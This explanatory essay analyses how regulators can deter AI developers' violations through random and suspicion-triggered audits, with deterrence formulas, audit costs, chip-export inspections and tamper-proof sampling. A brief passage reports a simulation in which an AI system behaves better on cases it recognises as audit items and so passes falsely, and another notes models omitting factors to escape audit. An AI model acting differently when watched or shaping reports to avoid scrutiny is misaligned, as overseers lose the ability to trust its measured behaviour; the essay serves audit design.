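# Suspicion-triggered and random audits of AI developers: when targeted review is enough to deter violations

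## Audits, violations and deterrence

An audit of an AI developer is an outside check on whether the developer follows the rules and reports truthfully on its work. Audits take money and scarce expert time, so a regulator overseeing many developers has to choose what to check. It can audit whatever looks suspicious, choose targets at random, or do some of each. The choice affects how developers behave, because a developer tempted to break a rule will weigh the gain against the chance that an audit will expose the violation.

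In a hypothetical example, a regulator oversees developers who together carry out 1,000 training runs a year. A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, in which an AI model learns from data. For every run, developers must truthfully report how much computing power it used, which chips it ran on and where, and how the resulting model performed on safety tests. The regulator has enough staff to examine only some of the runs.

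A developer can break this rule by carrying out a run without reporting it, or by reporting the run but misreporting a safety test, for instance by submitting the best of several results as if it were the only one. It can also divert chips by using them somewhere other than where it declared. Chip diversion has already led to criminal charges. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment on 8 December 2026 alleging that an electronics executive conspired with other businessmen to divert servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China. The accused is not an AI developer, but the decision has the same structure, because anyone who diverts chips gains if nobody looks but loses if they are caught.

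### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as independent third parties using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. The access requirement excludes most current outside testing, since a researcher who probes a public chatbot has only the access any customer has. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a narrower check, in which an outsider assesses only whether a company follows its own safety framework.

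*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides AI audits into those of governance, of security and of the model itself. Auditors read samples of training and testing logs, check records of how the company allocated its computing power, and review the documents behind a decision to release a model. They rerun some of the company's safety tests to check the reported results. They also interview staff, partly to learn whether decisions follow the written policy.

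What an audit can detect depends on its depth, which Brundage and colleagues grade using four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, auditors typically have a few weeks, can query several versions of the model, see a limited set of internal documents and take most of the company's statements on trust. They cannot detect an undisclosed training run. A level 2 audit takes months and can expose cherry-picked test results, but it would still miss an undisclosed run. Level 3 involves continuous monitoring over several years, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to detect major undisclosed runs if the accounts of computing power are good enough. Level 4 would detect even fairly small hidden runs. In January 2026, the group considered level 3 very difficult at the least and level 4 infeasible.

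So the regulator in the example could send level-1 auditors to look at every reported run and still have no real chance of catching an unreported one. *Audit accuracy* is the probability that an audit of a real violation finds it. It varies by violation, so the same team may be good at spotting misreported tests and nearly useless at finding hidden runs. Unreported runs also can't be selected from a register of reported runs, so an audit for them has to start from the developer or its data centres and check whether the registered runs account for all the computing power used.

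Examining everything in depth would be too expensive for the regulator. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, a level-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. A separate level-2 audit for each of the 1,000 runs would cost around $1 billion a year or more, which overstates the expense because one audit of a company can cover several of its runs. Even a much smaller programme needs people who are hard to hire. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

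Practice has changed since December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. They described outside assessments as voluntary, mostly one-off, and concentrated among a few developers. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. These arrangements rest on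 company pledges rather than legal duties to be audited. They also differ considerably from the example, in which the regulator, not the developer, decides who gets audited.

### Two ways of choosing whom to audit

A *suspicion-triggered audit*, or targeted review, takes place only when a signal about a developer, a report or a training run reaches a set threshold. For example, a regulator might compare the electricity a data centre drew with the computing the developer reported there, and score each report from 0 to 100 according to the mismatch. If the threshold is 70, a score of 70 or more raises a *flag*, and auditors examine only flagged reports.

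A flag gives the regulator a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. A faulty meter can trigger one. Violations that don't affect the electricity figures, such as misreporting a safety test, won't be flagged at all. The regulator can lower the threshold to 50 to catch some violations it would otherwise miss, but it will also spend more of its time on honest developers with untidy records.

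In a *random audit*, the regulator picks the target by chance, regardless of the signals. If it picks 50 of the 1,000 runs this way, every run has a 5% chance of being audited, including those with clean reports.

In this field, a "trigger" can be an event as well as a suspicion. Brundage and colleagues recommend event-triggered reviews after a major training run, a model release or a significant incident. An incident may be a sign that someone broke a rule, but a release is not, since honest and dishonest developers both release models. A review that follows every release is therefore a routine check.

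### The deterrence condition

Whichever method the regulator uses, what reaches the developer is a probability of detection. Let *g* be what the developer gains by breaking the rule, such as a product launched three months earlier or the price of a safety test it never ran. Let *L* be the *loss if caught*: everything that detection costs it, meaning the penalty plus whatever part of the gain the regulator takes back. Let *q* be the probability of detection. The developer collects *g*, and with probability *q* it then loses *L*, so on average the violation is worth *g* − *qL*. Compliance, as the baseline, is worth zero. A risk-neutral developer, which cares about the average outcome and not about the spread around it, therefore complies when

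*q* × *L* ≥ *g*,  or equivalently  *q* ≥ *g* / *L*.

The ratio *g* / *L* is the *required detection probability*. If the gain is $20 million and the loss if caught is $100 million, it is 20 / 100, or 20%. The loss might consist of an $80 million penalty plus repayment of the $20 million gain. A developer would then end up $20 million ahead if it escaped detection and $80 million behind if it was caught.

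| Detection probability | Expected loss | Average value of violating | Risk-neutral developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +10 | violates |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | indifferent, taken to comply |
| 30% | 30 | −10 | complies |

At exactly 20%, the developer has no reason to prefer either course. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) assumes that an indifferent party does not commit the act, and the "at least" in the condition relies on the same assumption. In practice, a regulator would want a figure somewhat above 20%.

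The condition comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the person's utility function. For a risk-neutral person, utility is just money, so the expression simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, which is the *g* − *qL* above in different notation. Polinsky and Shavell trace the underlying idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and credit Becker with the first formal economic statement and with treating the probability of detection as something the state chooses.

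In AI, the fine may be the smaller part of the "loss if caught". *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyzes audits of *machine unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example because a person has asked for it. There, an operator that fails an audit pays a fine and also loses some of the model's usefulness, because it must then do the unlearning it skipped. A developer that had to withdraw a model trained in an unreported run would be in much the same position. If the total loss is smaller than the gain, the ratio rises above 1, and no amount of auditing will deter the violation.

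Becker denied that this approach requires perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. He pointed out that practically all theories of crime agree that a higher chance of conviction reduces offences, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly". The sharp cutoff at 20% is a feature of the model. A risk-averse developer, which dislikes the gamble itself, would give up the violation at a lower probability. Deterrence depends on the probability the developer believes in, so audits that developers haven't heard of don't deter them.

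Developers will also differ in how much they stand to gain from a violation. A detection probability of 20% with a loss of 100 deters everyone whose gain is 20 or less, but not a developer that stands to gain 30. Polinsky and Shavell build this variation into their model and conclude that when detection is costly, the best policy usually leaves some harmful acts undeterred. The last few violators to be deterred are those whose gain roughly equals the harm they do, so stopping them achieves little and still costs money. That argument is much weaker where the harm to others far exceeds anything the developer could gain, which is the worry behind much of AI regulation.

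### Deterring violations and finding them

An audit regime's catch rate, meaning the number of violations its audits find in a year, is a poor measure of how well it deters violations. Suppose that in each of the 1,000 runs, the developer gains 20 by violating and loses 100 if caught. With a detection probability of 10%, the deterrence condition fails, so all 1,000 developers file false reports and the regulator catches about 100 of them. With a detection probability of 20%, the condition holds, so nobody violates and the regulator catches no one. The second regime looks worse by catch rate, even though it deters every violation.

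The same point follows from Becker's algebra, where the number of offences cleared by conviction is *p* × *O*, the probability of conviction times the number of offences. When *O* is zero, so is the number cleared, however high *p* is. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the threat of punishment is enough to make everyone meet the legal standard, and nobody makes mistakes, the state never has to impose the sanction. It still has to pay for detection. In the example, the audits must continue even though they find nothing, because the 20% chance of detection keeps the reports true.

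The catch rate is harder to interpret under more realistic assumptions. Suppose the gains are spread evenly between 0 and 40 across the 1,000 runs, and the loss stays at 100. At a detection probability of 10%, every developer with a gain above 10 violates, so there are 750 violations and the regulator catches 75. At 30%, only developers with a gain above 30 violate, so there are 250 violations and the regulator again catches 75. The regulator's annual report would show the same number of offenders caught in both cases, even though there are three times as many violations at 10%.

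A count of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. A regulator would see it if every developer complied, but also if its audits could not detect the violation at all, as with level-1 audits and unreported runs. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs an estimate of the number of violations that does not depend on the ones it caught.

Finding a violation is useful even if it does not deter other developers, because a regulator that discovers a dangerous model can have it withdrawn. The deterrence condition applies only to violations that a developer chooses. Some false reports are mistakes, and the threat of an audit cannot deter a developer that does not know it is breaking a rule. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between error and deliberate deception, and expect audits at the two lower levels to be much better at catching error.

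## How random audits deter

A random audit exposes a violation only if the regulator happens to pick that case and the auditors then find what is wrong. Let *r* be the share of cases the regulator audits and *a* the audit accuracy. The detection probability is then *r* × *a*, and the deterrence condition becomes

*r* × *a* ≥ *g* / *L*,  or equivalently  *r* ≥ (*g* / *L*) / *a*.

The minimum random audit rate that deters violations is the required detection probability divided by the audit accuracy. In the earlier example, the required detection probability was 20%. If auditors find 80% of the violations in the runs they audit, the regulator has to audit 25% of runs, or 250 of the 1,000. If they find only 50%, it has to audit 40%.

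The regulator can use the formula without knowing what violations look like from the outside. It needs no scores or thresholds, and a developer can't lower its chance of an audit by filing tidy reports. But the regulator does need a complete list to draw from, and a register of reported runs leaves out the unreported ones.

The regulator also has to estimate the gain from lying, which the developer knows far better. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) sets the audit probability high enough that lying leaves the developer worse off than telling the truth by a fixed margin. Lying then stays unprofitable as long as the regulator underestimates the gain by less than that margin.

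Random auditing becomes expensive as the gain approaches the loss if caught. With a loss of 100 and an audit accuracy of 80%, the numbers are:

| Gain from violating | Required detection probability | Random audit rate | Audits per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 125 |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 250 |
| 40 | 40% | 50% | 500 |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 90 | 90% | 112.5% | impossible |

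Above a gain of 80, auditing every run would not be enough to deter violations. Even the 250 audits in the second row would cost about $250 million a year, at about $1 million per level-2 audit, if each covered a single run. Full compliance would not reduce this cost, because under purely random auditing the *audit load*, the share of all cases the regulator audits when everyone complies, is *r*.

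Some papers, such as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), instead write the threshold as gain / (gain + penalty). In this version, a violator who is caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty, so the total loss is the sum of the two. Parshall adds that someone who expects great benefits from a frontier model is much more likely to take the risk, so inspectors should aim for a higher detection probability.

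### Finding at least one violation

A regulator may also ask how many audits it needs to find at least one violation. If a share *v* of cases are violations and every audit of a violation finds it, *n* random audits find none with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ. If an audit of a violation finds it only with probability *a*, *a* × *v* replaces *v* in both formulas.

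Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) rely on this arithmetic in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI now writes so much of the leading labs' code that the people responsible no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without using AI. If they fail, development and any dependent release stop until they fix the problem.

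If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter have a just over 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). For the same chance, auditors need 44 audits if 10% of the work would fail and 90 if 5% would. With only 17 audits and a 5% failure rate, the chance drops to 58%. These figures assume random selection and independent failures, and Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to rely on signs of risk when failures are rare.

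Deterrence can require larger samples than these. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training runs break the rule. Ninety random audits would find at least one of them with about 99% probability, but each violator would face only a 9% chance of an audit, well below the 20% needed to deter. Deterrence would require 200 audits, even if auditors never missed a violation. With 10,000 runs and the same share of violations, 90 audits would still almost certainly find at least one, but deterrence would require 2,000.

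The relevant probability of detection depends on who decides to violate and who bears the consequences. If a lab finishes 500 pieces of research in a quarter and 17 are audited, a team that never read its own code has a 3.4% chance of having to explain it. If managers have let teams stop understanding 25% of the lab's work, there is a 99% chance that the auditors notice. Comprehension audits therefore put more pressure on managers than on any one team, which suits the audits' stated purpose of detecting a systematic loss of understanding.

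The two calculations coincide when one violator commits all the violations and finding any one of them exposes the violator. Parshall studies such a case, in which a developer splits a secret training run across many small sites in the United States, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Inspectors don't know where the sites are, so they draw from a list of businesses large enough to hide one. For clusters of 16 chips, Parshall estimates about 235,000 such businesses.

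A run of 10²⁶ computing operations would need around 130 sites to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites in that time. A run a tenth of that size would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year. Parshall's worst-case figures are about 6,700 and 40,000. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. These estimates assume that inspectors always detect a site when they visit it. If they did so only half the time, they would need about twice as many inspections.

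### Inspecting exported chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early proposal to inspect a random sample of a developer's AI chips for evidence of forbidden training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) later proposed a register of who holds each advanced chip, with random audits to detect diversion. It argues that auditors would not need to check every chip or seller, because a data centre capable of frontier training needs a large number of chips.

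The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers a more detailed plan. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that foreign buyers of AI chips hire private auditors accredited by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. The auditors would make random visits to data centres, compare the number of servers with the number they expect, and examine a few servers more closely. Grunewald cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers probably brought more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

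For every million chips, the plan needs about 70 inspections a month to have a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided the auditors visit larger sites more often. Those 420 visits can cover a million chips because each visit covers a whole site. As a simplified example, suppose the chips were split equally among 140 data centres, with about 7,000 in each. If every visit went to a data centre picked at random, the chance that a given data centre escaped all 420 visits would be (139/140)⁴²⁰, or about 5%.

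A 95% chance of detection would deter any diversion whose gain is at most 95% of the loss if caught. But the 95% applies to a randomly chosen chip, and smugglers can choose which site to divert from. Auditors visit larger sites more often, so diversion from a small site is less likely to be detected. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detection at the least-visited sites.

Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and treats this as an upper bound because competing auditors would look for cheaper methods. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection.

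The current volume of checks is far lower. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering every kind of controlled good. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications, which take place after the goods leave the United States. Grunewald's plan would need 840 inspections a year for each million chips, nearly half of that total.

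The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 verifications for 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, a rate of 0.0097%. If the bureau had picked those exports at random, the loss if caught would have to be more than 10,000 times the gain to deter a violation. Its specialists instead use shipping records, licences and intelligence to look for high-risk shipments, so a shipment that looks ordinary has an even smaller chance of being checked.

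The inspector general also found that 23 of the 642 verifications selected over five years never took place, and that BIS management learned of this only through the audit. In the formula, *r* is the share of cases that auditors examine, which can be lower than the share the regulator selects.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026), also at the institute, considers on-site inspections labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports rather than make them routine. If Grunewald's estimate is right, cost alone is a weak reason to limit inspections this way, at least when importers pay. Finding enough qualified inspectors could be harder than paying for them. The estimate is untested, since no accreditation system for such auditors existed as of July 2026.

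### Draws that a developer cannot steer or foresee

The formula assumes that the developer has no influence over the draw. That assumption fails if the developer draws the sample itself. For example, a developer that has to show an auditor a random 10% of its 1,000 safety-test records can draw several samples in private and submit the one that looks best.

In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate the penalty needed to deter a violation. If there is one bad record and the auditor sees an honest 10% sample, the chance of detection is 10%, so the penalty on top of the forfeited gain must be at least 9 times the gain. With a 5% sample, it must be at least 19 times the gain. If the developer can secretly draw five 10% samples and choose which one to submit, the auditor sees the bad record only when it appears in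 all five. The probability of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

Hidden draws help a developer less when more of its records are bad. If ten of the 1,000 records are bad, making five draws instead of one raises the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. If fifty are bad, it raises the chance from 0.45% to about 2%.

To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the developer commit to its records before anyone knows which ones will be sampled. The developer computes a *hash* of each record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the record changes, and sends the full list of hashes to several independent servers, which log when it arrived. Moments later, a public randomness beacon publishes a random value that determines which records the developer must reveal. The beacon is a network of computers that publishes a new value every few seconds,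 and no single member can predict or control the result.

Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards and check that the developer revealed the right records. If the developer withholds one, the auditor should count it as a failure. The developer must also register each audit under a name agreed in advance. An honest server accepts only one list per name, so the developer can't secretly start again after an unlucky draw. This protection requires only one honest server among those the auditor requires, as long as the beacon is sound.

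The procedure takes little computing time. Hashing and listing 100,000 records took a fifth of a second in the group's tests. But it guarantees only a fair sample of the records on the list. A developer that leaves a training run off the list will pass, so the regulator needs another way to check that the list is complete. The regulator also has to tie each audit to an identifiable company, because a developer that can register under new identities can try again.

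Even if the draw is fair, random audits won't deter a developer that learns which runs the regulator will audit before deciding whether to violate. It can comply in those runs and violate in the others. Deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks an audit is when it makes that decision, and for a run it knows won't be audited, that chance is zero.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, puts numbers on a related problem, in which an AI system recognises that it is under audit and behaves better. In the simulation, the rules allow a failure rate of 5%, the system's true rate is 6%, and an auditor tests 400 cases. The system fails 60% less often on cases it recognises as part of the audit. If it recognises all of them, it wrongly passes with a probability of 74.3%. If it recognises half, the figure is 8.7%.

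deVadoss's remedy is a *sealed audit*. The auditor secretly picks a random subset of the system's real work and publishes an encoded version of the selection before the work begins. The code hides the selection but prevents the auditor from changing it later. After the work is done, the auditor judges the selected cases and reveals the choice. Because the system cannot tell which cases count, the probability of a false pass falls to 0.2%.

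These calculations use invented data and concern AI systems rather than companies, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that knows where auditors will look. A sealed audit also needs an independent judge, because a developer that controls the judging can corrupt the result no matter what is sampled.

Auditors don't always need cryptography to keep a selection secret for long enough. Bodkin and colleagues propose telling researchers about a comprehension audit only after the auditors have prepared, and holding the meeting so soon afterwards that no one has time to catch up on work they never understood.

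### Random audits of self-reports

So far, every case has had the same chance of an audit. When developers file reports, the regulator can sometimes save money by basing that chance on what they report. Economists have studied this as *costly state verification*, where one party knows the facts and the other must pay to check them.

Robert Townsend introduced the problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's main model, a borrower reports its earnings to a lender, who checks the accounts whenever the borrower claims it cannot repay in full, and never otherwise. Checking every such claim prevents lying but is wasteful, because a borrower would also tell the truth if a check were likely enough. Townsend pointed out that checking at random could do better.

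Kim Border and Joel Sobel found in *Samurai Accountant* (1987) that the chance of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises, since people gain by claiming to be poorer than they are. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that the best policy audits reports at random rather than with certainty, and rewards people when an audit confirms their report.

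A developer might falsely report that a model passed a safety test, but it has no reason to falsely report a failure. The regulator can therefore audit only the reported passes. If developers honestly report failures for 300 of 1,000 runs, auditing 25% of the other 700 takes 175 audits instead of 250, with the same deterrent effect.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) give a general version in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, where people claim benefits and the authority announces an audit probability for each kind of claim. A false claim doesn't pay if its audit probability is at least the extra money it brings over a true claim, divided by the penalty. Das and colleagues mention that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If the whole turnover counts as gain, auditing 10% to 20% of exporters would be enough to deter violations,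 provided the audits never miss one. The paper also shows that the authority does no better by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of claims, when each claimant is too small to affect that pattern.

The authority in these models commits to its audit rates in advance. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* explains that this commitment is necessary because a regulator that expects truthful reports has no reason to pay for checking them once they arrive.

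Varying the audit rate with the report can also backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies AI models that must report which factors influenced their answers. If the chance of an audit depends on the report, a model may be able to avoid an audit by leaving a factor out, whereas misreporting cannot reduce scrutiny if the chance is the same for every report. Auditing only reported passes is safe because a developer can avoid the audit only by reporting a failure, which gives up the benefit it would have lied to get. That safeguard disappears when a developer can make a report look harmless without giving anything up.

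## How suspicion-triggered audits deter, and why separation matters

To audit on suspicion, a regulator needs a signal that tends to look different when a developer breaks the rules, such as the mismatch between reported computing and electricity use in the earlier example. The mechanism is easier to see if we assume developers can't alter this signal, though they often can, and that changes the conclusions considerably.

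### From signal to penalty

Even honest reports score above zero on the 0-to-100 mismatch scale, because meters drift and cooling takes more power in hot weather. Suppose compliant runs score 40 on average and violations score 50. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of each set falls within 10 points of its average.

Auditors examine every report that reaches the threshold, and a developer whose violation they find suffers the full loss *L*. Let *h* be the *hit rate*, the share of violations that the trigger flags, and let *a* be the audit accuracy, as before. A violation costs the developer *L* only if it raises a flag and the auditors then find what is wrong, so the detection probability is *h* × *a*. A risk-neutral developer complies when

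*h* × *a* ≥ *g* / *L*,  or equivalently  *h* ≥ (*g* / *L*) / *a*.

This is the same condition as for random audits, with the hit rate replacing the random audit rate. The two methods differ in how many audits they require. Random audits select honest and dishonest developers at the same rate, so a 20% chance of auditing a violator means auditing 20% of honest developers too. A trigger can select the two groups at different rates. When everyone complies, its audit load is the *false-flag rate*, the share of compliant cases that it flags.

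With a threshold of 50, the regulator in the example flags half of all violations and 16% of compliant runs. With a threshold of 58.4, it flags 20% of violations and 3.3% of compliant runs. The higher threshold is enough if audits never miss a violation and the required detection probability is 20%. The regulator then audits about 33 of 1,000 compliant runs a year, whereas random audits would have to cover 200.

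Neither method can make up for weak audits. If auditors find only 10% of the violations in the cases they examine, even a trigger that flags every violation gives a detection probability of 10%.

### Comparing the two methods on a fixed budget

Suppose the regulator can audit at most a share *B* of all cases. Random audits deter the violation if *B* × *a* ≥ *g* / *L*. For triggered audits, the regulator sets the threshold so that a share *B* of compliant cases raise a flag. Let *H*(*B*) be the hit rate at that threshold. Triggered audits then deter the violation if *H*(*B*) × *a* ≥ *g* / *L*, so they deter at least as well as random audits whenever *H*(*B*) ≥ *B*.

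The hit rate is always at least as high as the false-flag rate, provided the regulator flags the right scores. For any score, the regulator can calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how often violations produce that score divided by how often compliant runs do. Averaged over all compliant runs, this ratio is exactly 1. If the regulator flags the scores with the highest ratios first, the average among the flagged compliant runs is at least 1, and the hit rate equals that average multiplied by the false-flag rate. In the example, the average ratio among compliant runs above the threshold of 58.4 is about 6, so a false-flag rate of 3.3% gives a hit rate of 20%.

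Audits triggered by an informative signal that developers can't alter therefore never have to be more frequent than random audits to deter violations. How much less frequent they can be depends on *separation*, which is how far signals from violations differ from those from compliance. The table gives the smallest audit load that deters a violation when audits are perfect and scores follow bell curves of equal width. The figures come from applying the two conditions above to invented distributions, not from published findings about real developers.

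| Shift in the average score caused by a violation | Load if the required detection probability is 20% | Load if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None (same as random audits) | 20% | 80% |
| Half a standard deviation | 9.0% | 63% |
| One standard deviation | 3.3% | 44% |
| Two standard deviations | 0.22% | 12% |

Imperfect audits raise the number of audits needed under both methods. If auditors find 80% of the violations they examine, they must examine 25% of all violations (a hit rate of 25%) to reach a required detection probability of 20%. At a separation of one standard deviation, suspicion-triggered auditing then needs 47 audits per 1,000 runs, compared with 250 for random auditing. At about $1 million per level-2 audit, that reduces the annual cost from about $250 million to $47 million.

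These savings depend on knowing what violations look like, which random auditing doesn't require. A regulator that believed violations shifted the score by two standard deviations would set the threshold at 68.4, expecting a hit rate of 20%. If the true shift were one standard deviation, the hit rate would be 3.3%, far too low to deter. The regulator couldn't detect the error from its flags as long as developers kept complying, because the false-flag rate would match what it expected. A regulator that misread the direction of the signal would do worse than chance, because auditing the 20% of runs with the lowest scores would catch only 3.3% of violations.

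The very low loads also depend on honest developers almost never producing extreme scores, as a bell curve implies. If a faulty meter pushed the score to 90 in 2% of all runs, the load in the two-standard-deviation case would rise from 0.22% to about 2.2%, because the regulator would have to audit nearly all of those runs.

The audit load is calculated assuming that everyone complies, so it doesn't show how the methods differ when many developers violate at once. Take the regulator with a threshold of 58.4 and staff for 33 audits. If one developer considers violating while the rest comply, it faces a 20% chance of an audit, which is enough to deter it. If all 1,000 violate, about 200 runs raise a flag and the regulator can examine only 33 of them. Each developer's chance of detection is then 3.3%, which is too low to deter violations. Mass violation can therefore sustain itself, just as compliance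 can. With 200 random audits, the chance of an audit is 20% no matter how many others violate. A regulator that relies on a trigger needs a way to bring in more auditors when flags surge, even if it rarely has to use it.

### The curve of hit rate against false-flag rate

The comparison is easier to see on a graph with the false-flag rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. Each threshold gives one point. If the threshold is high enough to flag nothing, its point is in the bottom left corner. As the regulator lowers the threshold, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where every case raises a flag. Engineers call this line a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

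Random auditing follows the straight diagonal between those corners, because it selects the same share of violations as of compliant cases. An informative signal gives a curve that lies above the diagonal. At a separation of one standard deviation, the hit rate is 26% at a false-flag rate of 5%, 39% at 10% and 56% at 20%. At two standard deviations, the hit rates at the same false-flag rates are 64%, 76% and 88%.

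A horizontal line at the hit rate that deterrence requires meets the curve at the load for triggered audits and the diagonal at the load for random audits. The curve is steepest near the bottom left, where the flagged scores are rare among honest developers, and flattens towards the top. A regulator that needs a hit rate of only 20% can stay on the steep part, but one that needs 80% also has to flag many scores that are common among honest developers. A separation of one standard deviation therefore cuts the load to a sixth of the random-audit load at a 20% hit rate, but only to a little over half at 80%.

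Only compliance can produce scores at the far end of the scale, so auditing those scores is a waste. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this point about people who report facts about themselves to a decision maker. It sorts their reports into sure truths, sure lies and suspicious reports, and recommends never auditing a sure truth.

The closest published analogue of the curve comes from arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the game theory of inspections back to work on disarmament in the 1960s. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), an inspector checks whether a state is complying with a treaty such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The inspector can make its test more sensitive, which lowers the chance of missing a violation but raises the chance of a false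 alarm. The inspector announces a false-alarm rate in advance, and the state decides whether to comply.

The state cheats below a critical rate, complies above it, and is indifferent at it, so the inspector does best by choosing exactly that rate. The method is the same as finding where the horizontal line meets the curve. But the arms control model leaves out inspection costs, and a false alarm itself hurts the innocent state. For the AI regulator, a false flag leads to an audit that clears the developer, and the main concern is the cost of that audit.

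### Deterring violations that raise no flag

A trigger can deter violations even if it would flag few of them. With a threshold of 58.4, only one in five violations would raise a flag, but the developer has to decide whether to violate before it knows its score. It gains 20 by violating and has a 20% chance of losing 100, so on average it gains nothing. Because it can't tell beforehand which violations would go unflagged, it is deterred from those too.

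This reasoning fails if the developer learns its score before it files the report, because it can then choose to lie only when the score is low. *Costless Information and Costly Verification* (Kattwinkel and Knoepfle, 2019) illustrates the effect of such knowledge with the example of a court. Half of the defendants are guilty. A pretrial investigation is right two times out of three, and a trial always reveals the truth. Suppose the court acquits every innocent defendant and half of the guilty defendants who admit their guilt. A guilty defendant will then admit guilt only if pleading innocent would lead to a trial at least 50% of the time.

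If defendants know what the investigation found, the court has to try half of all those who plead innocent, whatever the finding. If they don't know, it can try three-quarters of those who plead innocent after the investigation pointed to guilt, and none of the others. A guilty defendant has a two-thirds chance of a suspicious finding, so the overall chance of trial is still one half (two-thirds of three-quarters) and the deterrent is unchanged. But the court holds half as many trials, because only a third of innocent defendants look suspicious.

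In the terms used for AI developers, the investigation has a hit rate of 67% and a false-flag rate of 33%, and the court audits three-quarters of the flags. A guilty defendant who could see that the investigation had pointed to innocence could plead innocent without risk.

Secrecy matters in this example only because the chances of acquittal are fixed. In both this working paper and the version published in 2023, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that the court loses nothing by making its findings public if it can also change whom it acquits. Under the best rule, the court acquits a defendant without a trial if its finding is favourable enough, and any other defendant who demands a trial gets one. Their model has no fines, so the court can influence defendants only through its decision whether to acquit. A regulator that decides whether a model may be released can use that decision in a similar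 way. A regulator that only fines proven violations would have to keep its scores private until it has received the reports.

An average hit rate can also mislead. If unreported computing and misreported safety tests were equally common, and the electricity score flagged 80% of the first and none of the second, its average hit rate would be 40%. A developer choosing between the two violations would misreport the safety test.

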